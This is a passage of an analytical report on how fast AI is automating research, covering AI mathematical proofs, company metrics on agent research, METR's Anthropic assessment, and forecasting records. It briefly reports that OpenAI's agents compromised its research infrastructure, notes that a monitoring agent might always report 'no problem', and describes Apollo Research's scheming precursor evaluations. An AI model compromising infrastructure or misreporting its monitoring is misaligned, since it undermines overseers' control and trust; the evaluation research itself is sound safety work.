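The most advanced example is rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. AI systems at Insilico Medicine picked the target protein in about 2019 and then designed a molecule to block it. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a 12-week trial of the drug in 71 patients. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo, though each group had only about 18 people. Insilico Medicine gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial in September 2026,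 and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. The whole process would then have taken about a decade, compared with six weeks for the Riemann proof.

Much of this difference comes from the time experiments take. During Claude's work on the zeta function, its copies ran 2,400 commands in a day and a half, or more than 60 an hour. A team that must wait 12 weeks for each result can learn from about four a year. Better reasoning can make each experiment more useful, but it can't shorten the time a patient's lungs take to respond. The record of AI discoveries in medicine is therefore a poor guide to AI's current skill. Even if a model proposed a perfect drug today, the drug would probably not be approved until the 2030s.

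Slow experiments only partly explain why AI has been less successful outside mathematics. Machine-learning experiments are fast and cheap, so if speed were the only obstacle, AI would be as successful in machine learning as in mathematics. Agents do well on machine-learning problems with a clear score, but they failed in the shadow evaluations even though they had time and money left.

Two separate obstacles most likely hold back the experimental sciences. Slow trials delay proven treatments, and weak research judgement limits what agents can do even when experiments are cheap. Automated laboratories could reduce the first obstacle, at least for work on cells and chemicals. If agents' results then improved only a little, missing skills would be the larger problem.

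### Discoveries without the supposed precursor

FunSearch is the clearest case of a discovery made without the expected skill. Its language model belonged to a generation that did poorly on contest mathematics, but the system found a record-size cap set by writing many programs and keeping those that scored well. This supports the argument that search can replace a missing skill where a program can test for success.

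AlphaEvolve made its discoveries while the best agents were still weak at replication. Replication may not matter for mathematics, which has few experiments to rebuild. The systems that chose Rentosertib's target and designed the molecule were specialised tools from about 2019 to 2021, and would have failed almost any test of general research skill. A warning scheme that watched only general-purpose agents would have missed these discoveries.

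The results of 2026 are harder to classify, because the models that produced them had probably acquired most of the measured skills. But they show that AI can make discoveries on set problems long before it develops research judgement. In the same year that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, no agent wrote a follow-up paper that met all of a working scientist's conditions. A developer who expected good judgement to appear before major discoveries would have been surprised.

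Even a closely related result can be a poor guide to when a discovery will come. When Claude improved the bound on the zeta function's zeros in August, the Fields medallist James Maynard told Scientific American that "there is no pathway for any of these approaches" to the Riemann hypothesis. The proof came three months later and grew out of the method for finite fields. Maynard may well have been right about the August approaches, but ruling out one approach does little to help predict when a model will find another.

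It is less clear whether the Riemann proof came without theory-building, the further ability that Epoch AI had said to watch for. Williams reports that Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new link between separate areas. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) thought, on a first look, that the argument used the full power of modern work in two existing fields. That sounds more like a new link than a new theory, but nobody can be sure until people understand the proof.

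### Solved problems and the understanding they stand for

Many mathematicians think lists of solved problems measure the wrong thing. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that the real goal is understanding and that solutions are only a proxy for it. They also argue that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks.

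Tao, one of the signatories, had already explained how this could happen with Navier–Stokes. Engineers can simulate fluids well without knowing whether the equations ever break down, so the answer has little direct use. Mathematicians valued the problem because working on it would produce new methods. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution might arrive in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". If the answer is public but nobody can learn from it, there is less reward for finding a better argument.

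The Riemann proof is the strongest support for this objection. Alpöge hasn't mastered large parts of the argument, and a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Tao ranked the three results of 20 November by how well people understood them. The proof about frictionless fluids was readable, the new Navier–Stokes proof needed more work, and the Riemann proof, the most famous of the three, was the least understood and existed only as code.

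A proof that nobody can explain still has some value, because mathematicians can now rely on the thousands of published results that assume the Riemann hypothesis. They may also come to understand the proof, since Alpöge expects that people will be able to simplify it enormously. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) asks whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics as many people say it solved chess and Go. The comparison fails if mathematicians want explanations as well as correct answers.

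The objection matters for a warning system because a long list of solved problems may overstate how close AI is to open-ended discovery. A researcher who doesn't understand one result will find it hard to choose the next question. But a faster algorithm or a new way to break a code works whether or not anybody can explain it. Discoveries that nobody understands could be more dangerous, because people would have less idea of what might follow from them.

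Researchers could test the missing ability directly by asking a model to reduce the Riemann proof to an explanation that number theorists can teach and extend. The model would have to decide which ideas matter, because a proof checker cannot determine this.

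## What AI companies observe in their own research

AI companies can watch research skills develop on real projects, often in models that outsiders can't test yet. Their records cover the routine work between discoveries, so they can show which parts of research people hand to agents first. But the companies also decide what to measure, how to score it and what to publish.

### Agents write code but rarely set priorities

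OpenAI published reports on its own research in September and November 2026. For the September report, it sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents, measured in tokens (word-pieces), into the six phases of AI research that Epoch AI had defined.

| Phase | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
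| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployed systems, outside work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions |

In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category of agents' output. By August, agents were producing more in every category, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a very small share. According to OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

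This fits the benchmark record, in which skill at well-specified tasks came before judgement. But token counts probably exaggerate the gap, because a program can take thousands of tokens and a decision to abandon a project only one sentence. An agent also makes many small design choices while it writes code, and a classifier may count all of that output as building. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more direct measures, including how researchers divide their time and how much they use AI in high-stakes decisions.

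Some of OpenAI's evidence doesn't depend on classifying text. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance declined during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests went instead. Troubleshooting therefore seems to be one of the first kinds of research help that agents took over from people.

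### How often OpenAI's agents succeed alone

The November report estimates how often agents finished a task without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI updated its method for this comparison. In the September report, an AI agent had classified the outcomes, and OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find out what had happened. Leaving out uncertain cases makes the success rates more trustworthy, but it also removes much of the work that requires research judgement.

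Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Agents therefore finished more than twice as many of these tasks with help available as they did alone. The unaided rate may slightly understate the agents' ability, since a researcher can interrupt an agent that would have succeeded anyway. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", but its definition allows for human direction and covers only well-defined tasks.

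The unaided rates are lower than benchmark results would suggest. In February, METR estimated one public model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, which on its usual curve implies about 77% success on three-hour tasks. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents, using different models, succeeded unaided on 46% of tasks of roughly that length. Real research tasks are messier than test tasks, and the two organisations may also differ in how they estimate the time a human would need.

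Success varied even within execution. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded alone at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Monitoring may look easier than it is, because an agent that always reports "no problem" will be right whenever nothing goes wrong. The code that runs finished models has to be fast on a particular company's hardware, which might explain the low score. In July, METR (2026) warned that agents could do well on "toy" problems and still be unable to improve the highly optimised algorithms that leading companies use.

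A gap of 54 percentage points between two kinds of engineering is hard to fit into a simple order of phases. A developer who used "can do the engineering" as a precursor would need to specify which kind, because a warning based on monitoring could come much earlier than one based on serving code.

### Researchers choose what to delegate

Researchers give agents the tasks they think agents can do, and those choices change over time. OpenAI warned that, for this reason, its comparison doesn't isolate changes in capability. Grouping tasks by length helps, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in how clearly the researcher has specified them.

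An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose agents complete 60% of clearly specified tasks and 15% of vague ones. If 18% of the tasks that researchers delegate are clearly specified, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise that share to 69%, the rate rises to 46%, although the agents haven't improved. Such a large shift in the mix of tasks seems unlikely in seven months, so better agents probably account for much of OpenAI's increase.

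The bias could also run the other way, because OpenAI's researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks as the year went on, which would hide some of the agents' improvement. Researchers also had a different set of tasks to hand over in October than in March, because the work itself had changed. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Staff contributions to safety and alignment, which OpenAI tallied in workweeks, rose 77% between January and September.

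METR's trials with programmers had the opposite bias, because developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR (2026) adds that the second trial paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which may have made developers less willing to submit tedious tasks that they might have to do by hand.

A company could avoid most of these problems by drawing a random sample of its researchers' tasks and giving each one to an agent, whether or not the researcher expected the agent to succeed. Running new models on the same sample later would help show whether success rates rose because agents got better or because the tasks got easier. The sample would have to include decisions about what to study, with experts grading the agent's choices, or it would again mainly measure execution.

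### The work that Claude leads at Anthropic

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which could easily give Claude too much credit because an idea that two researchers worked out over lunch leaves less of a record than the code Claude wrote to test it.

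Claude could also lead a project without having chosen it, running every step of a study to answer a question that a person set, as agents did in the shadow evaluations. In that case the 26% would be better evidence about long, well-specified work than about open-ended discovery. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the trend could lead to a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, but that the company isn't there yet.

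Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from the figure that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that research could be close to fully automated by the end of that year. These dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. If February's share was 1% and growth is linear, Claude would lead half the work by about February 2027 and 90% by the end of that year. An S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches half by late October 2026 and 90% by February 2027. Neither curve allows for the remaining work being harder to automate, which is likely if researchers hand over the easiest work first.

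### More code and more experiments

Companies can count code and experiments more easily than they can judge research, and both counts have risen quickly. At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter reached a record high in August, though the company's computing power had also grown a great deal. Its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each day of human work. By October, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. OpenAI said the increase could reflect more activity, a shift to more expensive models, or other factors. None of these figures measure how many of the experiments produced new knowledge.

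Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR found that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, every economic model he applied to this increase implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output (Kwa, 2026). Kwa presents this as a personal view that some METR colleagues dispute.

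The assumption that code has stayed concise matters a lot. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and each project needs a fixed amount of code, even instant coding would only double the number of projects, and so the amount of code, by Amdahl's law. For code output to rise eightfold, either coding must have taken at least seven eighths of researchers' time before, or they must now write more code for each project. One reader of Kwa's analysis described the second pattern in product development, where easier coding let people test more ideas but they found good ones about as often as before. If research works the same way, code output could keep rising while the rate of discovery barely changes.

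Researchers' estimates of their productivity are another possible check. In answer to a hypothetical question in OpenAI's November report, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. By that estimate, six people with agents would get as much done as ten without, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive. Researchers would give up only 30% of their computing power, so computing power seems to limit their work more than headcount does.

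Anthropic has reported a higher figure of four times for Claude Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic values its AI as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including thinking and meetings, in each hour. The post describes this as very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) criticised a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

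### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to it from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

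METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

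METR also tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is now twice as fast as before and the contributions add up, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, but thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the first acceleration in late 2025.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that Anthropic's models may have started improving faster because the company began training them to reason, as OpenAI had done earlier. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and agents were still too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up a year later, and each company sped up only once. This explanation fits the public scores well.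 METR's case that AI caused Anthropic's speed-up rests partly on internal data that could settle the matter, but readers can't check most of it.

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its own findings depended on that evidence. It listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions include the analysis behind one of METR's most important conclusions, that it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

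Even without redactions, a company's summary can give a different impression from its data. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

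These differences affect how much warning outsiders get. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models as of July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk. The review came out on November 5, nearly four months later. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could suggest steady progress with one jump at Mythos, and that the faster trend became clear only when the internal models were included. Outsiders would therefore have had much less notice than the company.

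Acceleration also doesn't require an AI that can do open-ended research. The speed-up METR measured happened while people still supervised the work, and most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel the benefit of extra AI labour, but that such a shortage could still appear later. A lack of research judgement could limit progress in the same way. If it doesn't limit progress, a company could reach dangerously fast AI progress before its models pass any test of open-ended discovery, and a warning system based on such a test would not detect it.

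### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures a result of research instead of the amount of activity. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict each token of a text from those before it. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next, its average loss over *N* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Perplexity is *e*^*L*. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower loss means better prediction.

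In November, OpenAI published the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

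This evidence avoids some of the problems with the companies' other data. Researchers can't affect the result by choosing easier tasks to delegate, and no AI judge has to decide what counts as success. But OpenAI still chose the text and which figures to publish, and newer models may have trained on more code that resembles OpenAI's own code. A seven-times-faster fall in loss doesn't mean that research is seven times as fast, because a company can also lower the loss by training a larger model on more data.

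Human work could also explain the break. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The fall in loss may therefore come from both a backlog of human ideas and computing power that OpenAI couldn't previously use well. If so, progress should slow once OpenAI has caught up, whereas a speed-up from AI research assistance should continue or grow.

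Lower loss doesn't translate directly into research skill. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's loss curve and explains that loss helps forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss doesn't reflect the later reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could greatly improve its agents in that stage without changing the loss, and a warning system based on loss would miss the improvement.

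The opposite may have happened at OpenAI. On December 5, METR published a possible explanation for why the company's loss data show a sharp break while two indexes of finished models' capabilities do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that predicts text better might then gain less from reasoning at length, so its final scores would rise less than the fall in its loss suggests. That fall will have been an early warning of stronger models if later training fixes the weakness, but a false alarm if the scores never catch up.

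## How past precursor tests and forecasts performed

We can't tell whether the fall in OpenAI's loss was a real warning until there are stronger models. Older warnings are easier to judge because we now know what followed them. Apollo Research has checked one set of its own precursor tests against later results, though those tests were meant to predict scheming rather than scientific ability. Forecasters have also made dated predictions of benchmark scores and discoveries.

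### Apollo Research's check of its own tests

In May 2024, Apollo Research built tests of two skills that it thought an AI would need to scheme, and used them to assess GPT-4o. That December, it published tests of scheming itself. In *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025), Apollo examined whether the May tests would have predicted scores on the December ones. It ran each of 22 models 100 times on every test. Each test had easy, medium and hard versions, and the easier versions gave more hints.

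The evaluators first compared both sets of scores with a general capability score from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. General capability had a correlation of 0.816 with the precursor scores and 0.412 with the direct scores, though the second correlation was not statistically significant. General capability therefore accounted for about 17% of the variation in the direct scores (*R*² = 0.17), and the precursors had to account for more than that to be worth using. If general capability were the only thing the two sets had in common, the correlation between them would be about 0.34 (0.816 × 0.412), and the precursors would account for about 11% of the variation.

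Apollo Research found low *R*² values when it predicted the direct scores from the precursor scores. It also tested ten precursor thresholds against ten direct ones at each difficulty level, looking for pairs that would have given warning. Some pairs had few misses, but often only because the direct threshold was so high that almost no model could reach it. Many pairs had misses when the precursor threshold was at least as high as the direct one. Apollo judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions, even though it was choosing thresholds with hindsight that nobody could have had in May 2024.

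The easy precursor tests were somewhat useful for predicting the easy direct tests. The hard precursor tests were useless or misleading, because many depended on a single unexpected insight that even very capable models missed, so those models scored zero on a skill that was supposed to come early. A test of research skills could easily have the same flaw if, for example, every replication in it depended on spotting one odd detail in the paper.

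Apollo Research calls this a small piece of evidence, less rigorous than a published paper, and says other precursor tests might do better. Its direct tests also partly measured whether a model was inclined to scheme, which an ability test can't be expected to predict. That problem should be smaller in science, where evaluators mostly want to know what a model can do. But the precursor and direct tests for scheming both used short tasks with a simple scaffold, and similar formats tend to produce similar scores. Science tests lack that advantage, because rerunning a paper's code has much less in common with a research project that lasts six days.

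The check compared the same models' scores, not when they reached a threshold, so it didn't measure lead time. Its main recommendation is to test the target ability directly where possible, and to try to build a direct test before using a precursor. The shadow evaluations and Into the Unknown are early versions of such a test for open-ended research.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Nobody seems to have published a similar check of replication, hypothesis or experiment-design tests. The closest evidence is forecasts of scores on research-related benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers, forecast the best scores at the end of 2025.

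| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, although the RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and a stronger model might have scored higher. During the survey, OpenAI's o3 raised the starting scores to 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, which made those forecasts easier for people who answered late.

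The same people did less well on questions about the consequences of the scores. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average squared error of those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to say much about skill, but the forecasters also expected leading AI companies' annualised revenue to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

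People who expected human-level machines before 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as well as people who expected them later. Epoch AI notes that people can agree about next year's scores and disagree completely about how much those scores matter. Its example is RE-Bench, whose tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real AI research. A developer could therefore forecast a precursor score perfectly and still not know when the target ability would appear.

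Forecasts made further ahead were much worse. In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with records of unusually accurate forecasts) made predictions about AI, climate and other subjects. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by the date it did, and experts on AI gave it 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three language-model benchmarks. For MATH, a set of competition problems, superforecasters gave a 9.3% probability to the score that models achieved, and the experts gave it 21.4%.

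Across all the subjects, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat the formula. This tournament favored the formula because many questions were about things that change slowly. Even so, a precursor test should beat a simple trend line before anyone relies on it.

### Time-horizon forecasts that lasted a few weeks

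In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR measured by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra added only a little to allow for the recent acceleration. A month later, Cotra wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that the forecast was already much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours.

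Something similar happened with forecasts of 80% horizons in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Between 20 April and 11 May, its experts predicted that the record would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and its superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

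The median expert expected models to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, meaning that they would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028. If horizons kept doubling every four months after May, models would have reached eight hours in late October 2026. METR has too few long tasks to check this easily. Once models can complete nearly all the tasks in a test, a forecast based on that test can become impossible to score.

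### Forecasts of AI discoveries

In *AI progress and recommendations* (6 November 2025), OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Ten months later, it announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. The forecast didn't rule out a large discovery in 2026, but few readers would have expected such an announcement that soon.

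| Forecast | Made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: very small discoveries in 2026, more significant ones from 2028 | November 2025 | Proofs of famous open problems in 2026 |
| LEAP experts: 10% chance by 2027, and 20% by 2030, that AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | August–September 2025 | Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026 |
| Metaculus: median of December 2035 for an AI working independently to solve one | June 2026 | Navier–Stokes proof three months later, with people steering |
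| Metaculus: Riemann hypothesis resolved around 2035 | Just before the proof | Proof in November 2026 |

The LEAP experts disagreed widely about whether AI would help solve a Millennium problem by 2030. A quarter of them put the chance at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), those with high forecasts pointed to Olympiad gold medals and to computers' ability to check mathematics. Many also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press coverage later suggested he meant Navier–Stokes. His timing was off by about two months, though another company announced the proof.

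Experts with low forecasts argued that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Several thought that current language models couldn't make the necessary conceptual breakthroughs and that AI would need a new architecture. The two kinds of problem are very different, as these experts said, but AI got from one to the other sooner than they expected.

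Part of the gap comes from the prize's rules. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the prize, waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution, so the proof of September 2026 can't count before September 2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he put the chance for 2027 at 2% almost entirely because of this rule. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median. His 2027 forecast will probably score very well, even though AI had the ability more than a year before the deadline. A developer who wanted to use such forecasts to time its safeguards would need to ask when AI will have the ability rather than when a committee will recognise it.

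Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has a similar limitation. It requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, and only 17 people had answered it. A broader question by the Metaculus user isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, had 230 forecasters, who put the chance at 38% in November 2025. Many people could imagine AI solving the next problem before mathematicians did, but few expected it within a year.

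The rules don't explain the error about the Riemann hypothesis. As recently as July 2026, Metaculus forecast that it would be resolved in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many forecasters leave old predictions in place, so by November they probably expected a resolution before 2035, but nowhere near as early as 2026. Claude did no better. When a user asked about a 40-day window, it gave a 0.05% probability and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

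AI had already proved a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis, that every nontrivial zero lies within 3/8 of the critical line, which was a warning that a full proof might be close. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) describes a dinner the night before the announcement. Someone asked whether a full proof was still several years away, and Aaronson cited the weaker result as a reason not to be sure. Forecasters who had seen that result could have brought their forecast dates forward much further.

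When an event given a 10% or 20% chance happens, that alone doesn't prove the forecast was unreasonable. However, the errors about Olympiad gold, the time horizon, the Millennium problems and the Riemann hypothesis were all in the same direction. Because the same general progress in models lay behind them, they may share a cause and shouldn't count as four separate pieces of evidence of bias. People may also be starting to overcorrect. In the week of the Riemann proof, a betting market's probability that someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction.

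### Forecasts about open-ended research

Several researchers have brought their expectations forward because of these results, but they are now forecasting something different. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). Progress in fields where a computer can check the answer was a major reason for the change. METR's findings at Anthropic prompted other revisions, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects these along with the views of sceptics.

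Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, goes further. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a narrower disagreement between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gives about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The LEAP experts' median date for AI that outperforms top professionals in all mainly non-physical work was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. They answered before the summer's mathematical results.

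None of these forecasts has been proved right or wrong yet. Past underestimates give some reason to expect earlier dates, but almost all of them concerned tests and set problems. Applying this pattern to open-ended research assumes that success on checkable problems leads to good judgement on problems that can't be checked, which is what a precursor test is supposed to establish. AI research is partly checkable because a company can measure whether a new model is better, so Patel's argument is stronger for that field than for, say, biology.

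Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says the Riemann hypothesis was the mathematical result people had most clearly named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the same training methods to work on anything testable, including making AI better at building AI. The warning has now occurred, but whether it was correct depends on what happens next, and nobody agreed beforehand on how long to wait before judging it.

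Other statements about open-ended research are too vague to score. In November 2025, OpenAI described current systems as closer to 80% than 20% of the way to an AI researcher, but gave no test that could confirm this. A more useful forecast would give the date by which, for example, half of an agent's shadow-evaluation papers will receive an accepting grade from experts who don't know who wrote them. Forecasters who disagree about superintelligence could all make this forecast and learn fairly soon who was right.

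Forecast models can also inherit the weaknesses of a precursor. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project originally used METR's time horizons to predict when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. Once METR ran short of hard tasks, its measurements alone would have provided little new evidence for the forecast.

### How to run the same check on research skills

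Researchers could now repeat Apollo Research's check in science, because tests exist for both parts of projects and whole projects. ASI-Bench allows a very small version. If the precursor is a score of 70 with full instructions and the target is a score of 50 without being given the method, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting both pass the precursor. Only GPT-5.6 Sol reaches the target, so the precursor predicts correctly for one of the two models.

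A fuller check would use CORE-Bench for reproduction, ReplicatorBench for replication, and the tests of hidden mechanisms and experimental predictions for judgement. Because no paper in Into the Unknown met every condition, the target would have to be the share of conditions a model's papers met. Few models have scores on all these tests, so someone would have to run older models on the new tests and newer models on the old ones, with the same budget for each.

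A better scaffold, the software around the model, nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, so testing old models with today's scaffolds would make past warnings look earlier than they were. Running each model once with a scaffold from its time and once with a current one would separate the question of whether the test would have warned people then from the question of whether the skills develop in that order.

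Researchers could avoid choosing thresholds with hindsight by setting them using models released before a certain date and counting misses and false alarms only among later models. They should test a general capability score and a plain trend line the same way for comparison. Release dates would also let them estimate lead time, though only to within the gap between releases.

Running each model 100 times, as Apollo Research did, would be too expensive for long projects. Each shadow evaluation allowed $3,000 of model use, so 100 runs for each of 22 models would cost up to $6.6 million, not counting graphics processors or experts to grade the 2,200 papers. Three runs per model would cost up to $198,000, but luck would then have a large effect on each model's score. A cheaper plan would test many models on the precursor skills and test only those near the thresholds on whole projects.

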